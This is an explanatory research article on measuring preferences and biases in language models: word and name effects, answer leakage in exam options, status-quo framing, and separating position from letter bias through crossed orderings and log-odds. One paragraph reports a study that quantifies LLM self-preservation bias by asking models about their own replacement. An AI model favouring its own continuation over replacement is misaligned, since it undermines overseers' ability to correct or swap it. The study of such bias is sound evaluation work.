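If a model tends to pick an option because of its wording, swapping the order and averaging the results won't remove that bias, because the wording stays with the option whether it is listed as A or B.

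Single words can affect which option a model chooses. *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* (Alonso, 2026) asked 42 models to choose between two ordinary words, ten times in each order, with no context that favoured either. Averaged over both orders, the models chose "sweet" over "bitter" in 90.6 per cent of answers, "smooth" over "rough" in 88.3 per cent and "fast" over "slow" in 86.5 per cent. Word frequency explains little of this, since the more common word was preferred in only 19 of the 30 pairs. An item that offers a "fast" and a "slow" route to the same goal could therefore produce a strong preference that has nothing to do with the property under test.

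One short sentence before the question could reverse these preferences. After a sentence about black coffee, the share for "bitter" rose from 10.1 to 99.8 per cent. The effects were hard to predict. Alonso had expected a sentence about a bakery case to favour "sweet", but it cut the share for "sweet" from 90.3 to 38.3 per cent. Scene-setting details in a dilemma therefore need as much scrutiny as the options.

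Names can also affect the choice. In the comparisons by Blumer and colleagues, names more common among babies born in 2020 were chosen 65 to 75 per cent of the time, and names more common in 1960 only 34 to 42 per cent. A dilemma about whether to help Olivia or Susan may therefore measure a preference between the names. The easiest remedy is to leave names out. Where the options need them, the tester can swap them between roles, as *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) did with two invented currencies, the Tana and the Tenit, making each the preferred one in turn.

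#### Options that give the answer away

In a test of knowledge, a model may be able to pick the right option without seeing the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, examined 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. One question is what legal acts a child under 14 may perform. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". The civil code uses the term "minor", so anyone who knows the code can guess which option is right.

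Ovcharov hid the questions and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders. The model chose the correct option 38.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It was correct in all eight orders on 1,419 questions, while guessing would be expected to produce fewer than one such question in the whole bank. Shuffling made no difference to these items because the model chose the correct option by its content, whatever its position.

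A model that favours one letter can also beat chance with the question hidden, if the right answer often has that letter. Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92 per cent of items and scored 29.2 per cent without reading anything useful. To separate letter preference from the effect of the options' content, Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four places in turn. If content plays no part, the accuracy at each place is the rate at which the model picks that place, and the four accuracies add up to 1. For GPT-5.6 they added up to 2.01. With two options and the question hidden, the accuracies with the right answer as A and as B should also add up to 1 if content plays no part.

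Ovcharov's attempts to repair the bank failed. He removed every item that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders, and Haiku's score on the remaining 8,128 fell to 20.4 per cent. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5 per cent of those items right with the question hidden. Replacing the wrong options with true statements of law from other questions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's blind score to 16.8 per cent. A score that far below chance means the options still hint at the answer, since anyone can exploit it by avoiding the option the model prefers.

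Items from LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, didn't have the problem. Their options are references such as "i and iii", which point to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each scored 22.8 per cent. Testers should write options of this kind when they can, though many subjects need options that make sense alone.

#### Existing or new

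In the library draft, one course already existed and the other didn't. Wynes, Shah and Milardović (2026) isolated this difference in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they wrote 24 policy scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent. They presented each version once with the policy as a new proposal and once with it already in force.

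In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent. The chatbot advised against it. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it. Across 28,800 answers, six models backed a plan about 70 per cent of the time when it was already in place and 34 per cent of the time when it was new, figures also reported in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). Two newer models showed the same pattern. Advice on recipes and home heating did not clearly show it, so the size of the effect depends on the subject.

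People have the same tendency. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) reports that participants rated a town layout lower when they read that it was planned than when they read that it already existed.

A tester who asked only about existing plans would have found 70 per cent support and might have mistaken that for approval of the policies. The average of the two framings is 52 per cent, close to an even split, and the 36-point gap is the effect of the framing. When it isn't possible to make both options new, the tester should run both framings and report the average and the gap.

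A preference for the present state of affairs differs from a preference for doing nothing, and *CogBias* (2026) treats the two as separate biases with separate histories in psychology. An item can show which bias is at work if doing nothing would change the present state of affairs, as when a grant lapses unless someone renews it.

### Control items

Even a careful writer will miss some confounds, and control versions of the items can reveal them. The easiest control is to remove the background, as Pasternak did with every sentence pair. In a test with right answers, any accuracy above chance, after allowing for the model's preference for certain letters, then measures how much the options alone reveal the right answer. In a dilemma with no right answer, the tester compares the model's choices with and without the background. If they are the same, the model may be responding to the options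 alone. For the library item this wouldn't be a fault, because its options contain the whole trade-off.

Testing paraphrases shows how much the answer depends on the exact wording. Blumer and colleagues had a model reword the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. Small changes sometimes shifted which features the models favoured, often for no reason the researchers could see. Ovcharov's five rewordings moved the blind scores of three models by only 3 to 6 percentage points. The difference between the two findings is plausible, since wording should matter more when neither option is clearly better. Results should include the spread across paraphrases as well as the average.

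Some paraphrases should reverse the question. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models about replacing an AI system in opposite wordings, such as "Should we make this switch?" and "Should we fight to retain it?" It also gives the model the same decision in two roles, first as the system facing replacement and then as a neutral party. A preference for its own survival should appear only in the first role, whereas a general dislike of switching would appear in both. The example wordings aren't perfectly matched, because "fight" is more heated than anything in the other question.

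Translation is a harsher test because words rarely have the same connotations in two languages, and it shifted the choices of the models Won and colleagues tested. Translating the instructions and the options separately helps to find the cause of such a shift. When Ovcharov paired English instructions with Ukrainian options, GPT-5.6's blind score hardly changed (52.1 against 52.4 per cent), so the language of the instructions had little to do with its success.

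#### New items and published tests

A model's training data may include a published questionnaire and its scoring key. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality, values and morality. The models averaged 0.94 out of 1 at naming the trait that an item measures. GPT-5 could supply a missing keyword in 79 per cent of items. When asked to choose answers that would produce a given score, it missed that score by 0.10 points on average, compared with about 1.7 for random answers on a five-point scale.

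This is strong evidence that models can identify what the questionnaires measure, but weaker evidence that they have memorised them. When Han and colleagues asked models for an item by its number, the models' versions were on average no closer to the original than a plain description of the trait would be. A model can also infer that "I worry about things" concerns anxiety without having been trained on the questionnaire. Newly written items therefore prevent a model from recalling wording and published answers, but a capable model may still recognise the purpose of the test.

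Ovcharov tested whether a model had already seen public exam items by hiding one wrong option and asking the model to reproduce it. The examiner made up the wrong options, so their wording couldn't be derived from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6 per cent of cases, which suggests it had seen some of the items. But it was no better at answering those items blind than the rest, so memory doesn't seem to explain its high blind score.

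#### Pairs with a known answer

Before interpreting a difficult choice, the tester needs to know that the model reads the options at all, which a few pairs with an obvious answer can establish. In the library item, the choice could be between teaching 10 people for 20 hours each and teaching 10 people for 5 hours each, at the same price. Any model that follows the question should choose the longer course, whichever option comes first. These pairs should have the same layout as the real items, so that a change of format can't cause a failure.

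Such pairs would have caught the five models that gave Meyer and colleagues the same number 300 times, and probably also Llama 3.1 8B, with its run of As. If a model fails these pairs, its picks on the real items are not evidence of a preference for breadth or depth, and the tester should report the failure instead of a preference near 50 per cent.

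## Balancing the order and labels of the options

A question-answering system described in *PageRecall* (2026) got 84 per cent of 50 multiple-choice questions right, but its developers found that it had answered D 22 times, about twice as often as expected by chance. D was always the last option, so the system might have favoured either the letter or the position, and answers collected in a single order can't distinguish the two.

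The usual swap of two options doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of the label, because option X moves from first to second and from A to B at the same time. Separating them takes two more prompts, in which label B comes before label A.

### Four prompts that separate position from label

Let $L$ be the log odds that the model picks X, whatever its letter. Let $d$ be the effect of X's content, $u$ the effect of the first position and $v$ the effect of the letter A. The last two columns show how often two hypothetical models pick X, one influenced only by position and the other only by letters.

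| Prompt | First line | Second line | Log odds of X | Position only | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: X | B: Y | $d + u + v$ | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | B: X | A: Y | $d + u - v$ | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | A: Y | B: X | $d - u - v$ | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | B: Y | A: X | $d - u + v$ | 60% | 90% |

The usual swap consists of prompts 1 and 3, where the two models look identical. All four prompts together give

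$$d = \frac{L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4}{4}, \quad u = \frac{L_1+L_2-L_3-L_4}{4}, \quad v = \frac{L_1-L_2-L_3+L_4}{4}$$

The swap alone gives $d$ and the sum $u + v$, so a tester who wants just the content term needs only two prompts, as long as the effects are additive. The other two prompts matter when the result has to apply to another format, such as a list without letters. They also reveal effects that cancel in the swap. For example, with $u = 1$ and $v = -1$ the swap shows no bias, but the log odds differ by 4 between prompts 2 and 4.

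The remaining combination, $(L_1-L_2+L_3-L_4)/4$, should be close to zero. If it isn't, putting the letters out of order has changed the preference for X itself, and the simple sum doesn't describe the model.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, tested six models with these four arrangements. On Winogrande, a test with two options per item, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 changed its pick on 89 per cent of items when only the letters traded places, but on only 4 per cent when the options traded places and took their letters with them. The 7-billion version changed its pick on 4 per cent of items when only the letters moved and on 97 per cent when the options and letters moved together. So the larger model followed the letter, while the smaller one followed the position. Under the usual swap, both changed their pick on nearly every item.

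Researchers disagree about whether the order or the labels of the options generally have the larger effect. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and attributed the bias mainly to the option letters, because removing the letters usually eliminated most of it. But removing the letters also changes what the model has to write, which may explain part of the improvement. In the three commercial models that Wei and colleagues tested, however, reordering the options changed more answers than relabelling them in 17 of 18 comparisons.

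Position also seems to dominate in a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Ovcharov hid the exam questions, the model picked the first of the four options on 9.2 per cent of trials with Latin letters, 9.8 per cent with Cyrillic letters and 9.0 per cent with digits. How often it picked the last option did depend on the labels, ranging from 31.0 per cent with digits to 47.7 per cent with Cyrillic letters. However, the labels always appeared in their natural order, so these results can't distinguish an aversion to the first position from an aversion to whichever label starts a series. None of these findings predict what another model will do, so a tester who needs to know should run the four prompts on a sample of the actual items.

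### Other symbols, or none

Replacing A and B with more neutral symbols is easy, but the evidence that it reduces bias is poor. Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by the label of the right answer, calculated the model's accuracy on each of the four groups, and used the standard deviation of those accuracies as the measure of bias. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, GPT-3.5's bias was 5.5 points with A to D, 3.8 with digits, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with capitals in brackets. It was 6.1 when the model was told that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly.

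Having GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option from an unlabelled list worked much better. The bias fell to 1.0 and accuracy hardly changed (66.7 per cent against 67.2). The open models usually lost accuracy without letters, but Zheng and colleagues scored them differently, by the probability of each option's text. Some of these models, including Llama 30B, still had a marked position effect. Dropping the labels removes $v$ but not $u$, so the tester still needs both orders.

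A more drastic approach is to hide the options until the model has answered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had models answer in free text and then used a language model to match each answer to an option. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, the share of questions whose answer changed with the order of the options fell from 20 to 13 per cent, with no significant change in accuracy. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 6 points of accuracy and became no more stable. The method only works for questions that can be answered without seeing the options. In the library item, for example, the model can't choose between the two reading courses until it has seen both.

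Hanna and Feng also had models score each option alone from 0 to 100, which removes order but lets options tie, the same weakness that ratings have. Whether the answer counted as correct depended on a tie in 13 per cent of MMLU questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 21 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. For a two-option test, the simplest choice is still to label the options with ordinary letters and ask the question in both orders. A second version with written-out answers is also useful.

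### From two percentages to one estimate

Suppose a model picks X on 90 per cent of draws when X comes first and on 60 per cent when it comes second. The plain average is 75 per cent. On the log-odds scale the two results are

$$L_{\text{first}} = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.197, \qquad L_{\text{second}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405$$

The content term is half their sum, $d = (2.197 + 0.405)/2 = 1.301$, and the position term (strictly, position and label together) is half their difference, $b = 0.896$. Converting the content term back to a percentage gives

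$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.301}} = 0.786$$

So the model would pick X 78.6 per cent of the time if only content affected its choice. The average of 90 and 60 is lower, at 75 per cent, because a given shift in log odds changes a percentage less when it is near 100. Starting from 78.6 per cent, an upward shift of 0.896 adds 11.4 points, while the same shift downwards removes 18.6.

The gap widens as the bias grows. With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 3$, the model picks X 97.1 per cent of the time in one order and 7.6 per cent in the other. The plain average is 52.3 per cent, while the content term corresponds to 62.2 per cent.

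The plain average describes what the model does when both orders are equally common, so it is the right figure for predicting how often users will get X from a service that shuffles the options. It assumes nothing about how content and position combine. The log-odds estimate is better for comparing the strength of preferences between items, or between models with different biases, because a strong bias pulls every plain average towards 50 per cent. However, it assumes that the effects of content and position add together and, like Thurstone's scale, it has no finite value when the model picks X on every draw. A common fix is to add half a pick to each option's count before taking the logarithm.

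A correction that needs fewer queries rests on the same assumption. Zheng and colleagues treated the probability of a letter as the product of the model's general bias toward that letter and the probability it gives the option's content. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum used here. They estimated the bias toward each letter from about 5 per cent of the questions, which they asked in several orders. They then asked each remaining question once and divided out the estimated bias.

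Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested this correction across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. It made the letter counts more even but barely reduced the number of questions whose answer changed with the order. About 3.5 per cent of questions stopped changing and 2.7 per cent started. If every question had the same letter bias and the estimate were exact, no answers would still change with the order after the correction. The bias probably varies from question to question, though errors in the estimate may also contribute to the remaining changes. In a preference test, where each item's result matters, $b$ should be estimated from that item's own two orders.

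### Why close options suffer most

The log-odds formula also predicts that order effects will be largest when the options are closely matched in content. With the position term $b$ fixed at 0.896 and neither option better in content ($d = 0$), the model picks X 71 per cent of the time when it comes first and 29 per cent when it comes second, a gap of 42 points. When $d = 4$, it picks X 99.3 and 95.7 per cent of the time, a gap of less than 4 points. At temperature zero, every item on which $b$ outweighs $d$ shows letter lock.

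Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, had conjectured from the mistakes of GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT that position decides the answer when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. For example, one question asks what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale. The leading candidates were "overpriced" and "expensive", and both models' answers depended on the order of the options.

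Ok and colleagues have since found much stronger support. They used the gap between the two most probable letters, measured with the options in one order, to predict whether the answer would change in other orders. When a question whose answer changed was compared with one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap about 85 per cent of the time in a typical case. The gap still helped predict changes among questions the model got wrong in every order, so it isn't just another measure of accuracy.

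This makes knowledge tests a poor guide to position bias in preference tests. In Tamba (2026), *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, four commercial models answered questions from five MMLU subjects with the options in every possible order. The bias was statistically detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 per cent. Tamba concludes that finding no effect in a frontier model on MMLU means "not measurable, not unbiased". A dilemma about confidentiality and care is meant to have no easy answer, so $d$ may be small, and a bias too weak to show on exam questions could decide which option the model picks.

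### The size of the effect, then and now

Early estimates of the effect of option order were large, partly because of how researchers measured it. For each question, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose the order that helped the model most and the order that hurt it most. Accuracy differed between the two by 13 to about 75 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. These differences are worst cases that would not arise by chance.

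Zheng and colleagues moved all the right answers to the same letter. Llama 30B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1 per cent to 68.2 when the right answers were all at A, and fell to 41.2 when they were all at D. With the right answers at A, it scored higher than GPT-3.5, which had been 14 points ahead in the original order.

The consequences were worse for surveys, which have no right answers to guide the choice. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to 43 models. All of them favoured the answer labelled A, even when A could appear anywhere in the list. When averaged over the possible orders, the probabilities that models without chat training gave to each answer were nearly equal. Where a model seemed to resemble some part of the population,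 it was because that group's own answers were evenly spread. These models are several generations old, so the result shouldn't be assumed to hold for current ones without a new test.

On exam questions, the effect has shrunk in large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer through all four positions on MMLU. When models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points but didn't change GPT-5.2's. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even when asked to think step by step, so a small effect in English doesn't rule out a large one in another language.

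Part of what remains isn't an order effect. Ok and colleagues gave three recent OpenAI models the same MMLU questions with the options in several orders, and used one of those orders twice.

| Model | Answer changed on repeating the same order | Answer changed on reordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The difference was statistically clear only for GPT-6 luna. Someone who had run each order once would have reported that reordering changes a fifth of its answers, though most of those changes would probably have happened without reordering. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found a similar pattern on the American law-school admission test. Shuffling the options changed between 0.5 and 6.2 per cent of frontier models' answers and 25 to 30 per cent of small models' answers, with about as many changes for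 the better as for the worse. A test of order needs to measure both how stable answers are when a question is repeated and how consistent they are when the options are swapped. *Judging the Judges* (2024), on models that compare texts, treats these as separate measures.

Language models still show large order effects when they judge similar texts. In a benchmark by Lech Mazur (2026), models compared two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. The median model reversed its verdict in 45 per cent of decisive pairs, and GPT-5.4, the worst, did so in 66 per cent.

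Randomness alone can't explain the second figure. Let $q_1$ be the chance of picking X when it comes first and $q_2$ the chance when it comes second. If the two draws are independent, the verdict reverses with probability

$$q_1(1-q_2) + (1-q_1)q_2$$

Without an order effect, $q_1 = q_2 = q$ and this becomes $2q(1-q)$, which never exceeds one half. A rate of 66 per cent therefore requires an order effect. A judge choosing at random would reverse its verdict half the time, so the median of 45 per cent could come from position, from near-random verdicts on stories that hardly differ, or from both.

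Counting letters can also understate the problem. If a tester runs each two-option item once in each order, every item whose pick stays the same produces one A and one B. Only items whose pick changes can make the totals uneven. If $F$ is the share of such items and $g$ the fraction of them that got A both times, the overall share of As is

$$\frac{1}{2} + F\left(g - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is the two-option case of a result that Ok and colleagues prove for any number of options. With $F = 0.2$ and $g = 0.75$, the model's pick changes with the order on one item in five, but it answers A only 55 per cent of the time. When the changing items divide evenly between the letters, the total is exactly 50 per cent and doesn't reveal the order effect at all. Hanna and Feng found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Asking the model to reason first cut the unevenness across positions from 5.6 points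 to 0.8, but answers to more than half the questions still changed with the order.

### Which orders to run

The procedures in the table differ in what they balance and how many calls they need. The call counts are for one complete round of an item with $k$ options, and repeated draws multiply them.

| Procedure | Calls | What it balances | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, two options | 2 | Each option's place and letter | Which of the two caused the effect |
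| Four crossed prompts, two options | 4 | Place and letter separately | Effects that don't add up |
| Random order on every draw | 1 per draw | Place, on average | Chance imbalance within an item |
| One order and its reverse, $k \geq 3$ | 2 | A steady drift from first to last | A preference for outer or inner places |
| Rotations | $k$ | Each option in each place once | The influence of neighbouring options |
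| All permutations | $k!$ | Every arrangement | Nothing about order |

With two options, the two orders cover every rotation and permutation, so two calls completely balance the usual layout, and there is little reason to use fewer. Random order gives the same balance only in the long run. With 20 draws of one item, the orders split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about one time in nine. If X came first in 14 of them, the model from the worked example would have an expected score of 81 per cent instead of 75. The tester can correct for this by recording the order of every draw, working out the rate for each order and averaging the two. Randomising makes more sense when names, wording and order all vary at once and a full set of combinations would be too large.

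The number of calls can rise quickly beyond two options. Running all permutations takes 6 calls for three options, 24 for four and 120 for five, compared with 3, 4 and 5 for rotations. Running one order and its reverse always takes 2 calls, but with four options this only averages A with D and B with C. Ok and colleagues found that roughly half of a typical model's letter preference remained after this averaging. *PageRecall* uses three orders (the original, its reverse and one rotation), which also can't put four options in four places equally often.

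Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example of how rotations help. They asked a small Qwen model, with its weights stored at reduced precision, what would be most useful at home in a power failure. The model answered A in all four rotations, so each option would get one vote and a majority vote would tie. Averaging the probabilities gave "flashlights and extra batteries" 0.38, ahead of 0.24 for the runner-up, because the model gave A a lower probability when A was a bad answer. When a service returns just one letter per order, the tester has to use voting, unless they sample each order many times to estimate the probabilities.

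Averaging over rotations does not fully remove the effect of order. Khan and colleagues compared the average over four rotations with the average over the same rotations of the reversed list. In the two uncompressed models, the two averages still gave different answers on 19 and 15 per cent of questions, down from 42 and 28 per cent for single orders. One possible reason is that rotating a list keeps most neighbouring options together. A different set of four orders avoids this without adding runs. With options numbered 1 to 4, the orders 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132 put each option once in every position and once directly after each of the others. The gain may be small, since Zheng and colleagues got similar results when they replaced rotations with other sets of orders that balance only position.

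A balanced result isn't necessarily more accurate. In Ok and colleagues' tests, combining each order with its reverse raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models score texts by choosing from a list of five grades. Balanced orders brought the scores detectably closer to human scores in 8 of 12 comparisons, all with strongly biased judges, and never did detectably worse than a fixed order.

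Some options can't move freely. "All of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list, and Hanna and Feng found such options in 78 of their 1,140 MMLU questions. If a model changes its answer after one is moved, the cause may be the broken wording rather than a position effect, so these options should be rewritten or left out. The points of a rating scale also have to stay in sequence, so the only sensible orders are the scale and its reverse.

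## Telling indifference from a fixed answer letter

One of the dilemmas Won and colleagues wrote sets fairness against total benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B on all 20 draws with the options in one order, and on all 20 after they were swapped, so each option got half of the 40 picks. A model with no preference could have the same average, but separate results for each order can distinguish it from a model that always answers B. In the table, X is one of the two options, and each order gets 20 draws.

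| X's picks when X is A | X's picks when X is B | Average | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% | A preference for X or for its wording |
| 20 | 0 | 50% | Letter lock |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | No preference, or random answers |
| 13 | 13 | 65% | A weak lean towards X, though 40 draws can't rule out chance |
| 20 | 6 | 65% | A lean towards X under a stronger pull towards A |

Letter lock, where a model chooses the same letter even after the options are reordered, has at least three possible explanations. The model may have no preference between the options and default to one letter, it may have a weak preference that its bias toward the letter outweighs, or it may not be processing the options at all.

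### How often models lock

Won and colleagues put 18 dilemmas, in Korean, to nine models and summarised the 40 draws per dilemma in a concentration index. If $P_i$ is the share of picks for a designated side of dilemma $i$, the index is

$$\frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} 2\,\lvert P_i - 0.5\rvert$$

The measure equals 1 if the model always takes the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it takes each side half the time on every dilemma. Testers commonly read a low value as a sign of a neutral or hesitant model. Won and colleagues also counted the dilemmas on which the model's more frequent answer letter was the same in both orders.

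| Model | Concentration | Dilemmas with letter lock |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 of 18 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 of 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 |

DeepSeek, Opus and Sonnet look undecided, but they are also the three models that most often lock onto one answer letter. DeepSeek answered B on 95 per cent of all draws. Opus had a concentration of 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it didn't lock, against 0.17 on the other eleven. Sonnet scored 0.87 on its nine unlocked dilemmas and 0.09 on the rest. Picking out the unlocked dilemmas afterwards favours high scores, so 0.62 and 0.87 can't replace the overall figures. They still show that neither Opus nor Sonnet is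 undecided on every dilemma.

Across the nine models, concentration and the share of locked dilemmas correlate at −0.986. This follows largely from the arithmetic, and Won and colleagues describe it as a consequence of how they defined the two quantities. A fully locked dilemma has $P_i = 0.5$ and adds nothing to the index, so a model that locks on a share $\lambda$ of the dilemmas can score at most about $1 - \lambda$. Eight of the models reach between 82 and 100 per cent of that ceiling. DeepSeek slightly exceeds it, because the majority-letter rule also counts dilemmas that are only partly locked. A model's distance below the ceiling is more informative than the correlation. Haiku locks on one dilemma and could have scored 0.94, so its 0.77 reflects dilemmas in which it favoured one option but did not choose it every time.

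Answers locked to a position can also create an apparent difference between two groups of items. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments in which models chose between texts. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position in 72 per cent of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions, but in only 26 per cent of those involving other models' descriptions. In the raw averages, it seemed to favour its own texts about 20 percentage points less than the others. Among comparisons where it chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own texts 2 points more.

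### What changed with the access route

Won and colleagues first tested the Claude models through Anthropic's subscription client, a command-line program that adds its own system message. They then repeated the test through the raw API, the interface software developers use, and ran it again through the API with reasoning enabled.

| Model | Measure | Subscription client | Raw API | API with reasoning |
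|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Concentration | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Share locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 5 | Concentration | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Share locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Opus's concentration nearly doubled when the team changed the client. Reasoning was off before and after the change, so it can't explain the increase. Turning reasoning on afterwards reduced the locked dilemmas from seven to four without raising concentration. DeepSeek's concentration rose from 0.06 to 0.63, and its locked dilemmas fell from 18 to four, when the team replaced a client that restricted its reasoning with the API and let it reason. The team couldn't measure the effect of the client change alone for DeepSeek, because the model returns empty replies without a reasoning budget.

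Switching from the subscription client to the API moved the four Claude models' picks by 17 to 31 percentage points per dilemma, and Opus favored the other option on four of the 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 moved by only 1 and 5 points between OpenAI's client and its API, but a third client moved GPT-5.5 by about 25 points. Comparing companies' models through each company's usual client therefore mixes differences between models with differences between clients.

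The cause of the client's effect is still unknown. The client's system message is an obvious candidate, but the agent-style message described earlier didn't reproduce the effect when added through the API. Opus's API answers differed from its client answers by 34 points per dilemma with that message and 31 points without it.

Refusals also depended on the route. Opus never refused in the client, but refused on 74 of 720 draws in one run through the API. The stated reasons were that a single letter would distort a judgment that depends on the situation, or that the decision wasn't Opus's to make. Counting refusals as choices can produce false evidence of a lock, as happened when the team's first scoring program miscounted Haiku's refusals on one dilemma. A separate parsing fault gave Gemini a concentration of 0.11 instead of 0.80. The team caught both errors because it had kept the raw replies.

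Switching the prompts to English raised the concentration of Opus 4.8 from 0.66 to 0.82 and that of GPT-5.4 from 0.77 to 0.93, but lowered that of GPT-5.5 from 0.96 to 0.87. With reasoning enabled, Opus 4.8 also reasoned more often in English (562 of 720 draws) than in Korean (150 of 717).

With reasoning enabled, the later Claude Opus 5 still locked on three of the 18 dilemmas in Korean. In English it locked on at most one at each of the five effort settings. Raising the effort increased the number of draws that included reasoning from 0 to 157 of 720, but concentration stayed between 0.93 and 0.96.

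Reasoning can also strengthen the pull towards one answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. The pull grew in all four small open models that were tested with reasoning before the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 on the log-odds scale. The models also became more sensitive to the portfolios' returns, but not by enough to offset the stronger pull. A tester therefore can't assume that reasoning removes a lock, and has to measure its effect in the configuration under study.

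### The chance floor and a five-step check

A model that picks letters at random will sometimes give the same majority letter in both orders. With 20 draws in one order, the probability of a 10–10 tie is

$$\binom{20}{10}\Big/ 2^{20} = 0.176$$

The remaining 0.824 divides equally between a majority of As and a majority of Bs, 0.412 each. The two orders therefore share a majority letter with probability

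$$2 \times 0.412^2 = 0.339$$

About six of the 18 dilemmas would therefore look locked even without any pull towards a letter. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above six ($p \approx 0.017$ for Opus). Sonnet's nine could more easily have arisen without such a pull ($p \approx 0.12$), and Won and colleagues leave its case undetermined.

That verdict is probably too cautious. The floor applies to a model that is indifferent on all 18 dilemmas, but Sonnet showed strong preferences on nine. If its answers to the other nine had been coin flips, the same letter would have been the majority answer on all nine less than once in 10,000 tries. Even if one or two of the apparent preferences were also coin flips, chance would be a poor explanation.

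More draws raise the floor because they make ties rarer. It reaches 0.42 with 100 draws per order and approaches one half as the number of draws grows. Won and colleagues suggest testing each item's letter counts instead. A model unaffected by letter or position should give about 20 As in 40 draws however strongly it prefers X, because its extra As in one order become extra Bs in the other. For such a model, a count of 30 or more for either letter would occur at most about once in 450 items.

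The check that Won and colleagues recommend has five steps:

1. Ask every item in both orders.
2. For each item, record whether the majority letter is the same in both.
3. Report the share of locked items beside every concentration score.
4. Don't interpret a low concentration score until the uncertainty interval for that share, compared with the chance floor, rules out a lock within a tolerance set beforehand.
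5. If many items lock, also report concentration on the rest, and say that it describes only those items.

Even when some items lock, we can still tell when two models clearly take opposite sides of a dilemma. A lock can't explain such a disagreement, because a locked model sits near 50 per cent. Won and colleagues counted a disagreement only when both models were more than 10 points from the midpoint. By that rule, GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 disagreed on ten of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek didn't disagree with any other model, but its answers aren't evidence that it agreed with them.

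### What models do with a real tie

The chance floor assumes that an indifferent model splits its answers evenly. Buchanan and Foster tested this by giving twelve models 170 pairs of identical portfolios and having them choose without reasoning. Their score is twice the share of the less frequent letter, so an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same letter scores 0. Nine models scored below 0.1, meaning they put at least 95 per cent of the probability on one letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000 and GPT-4o 0.009. Only Llama 3.1 8B (0.84) and Gemma 2 9B (0.80) came close to an even split.

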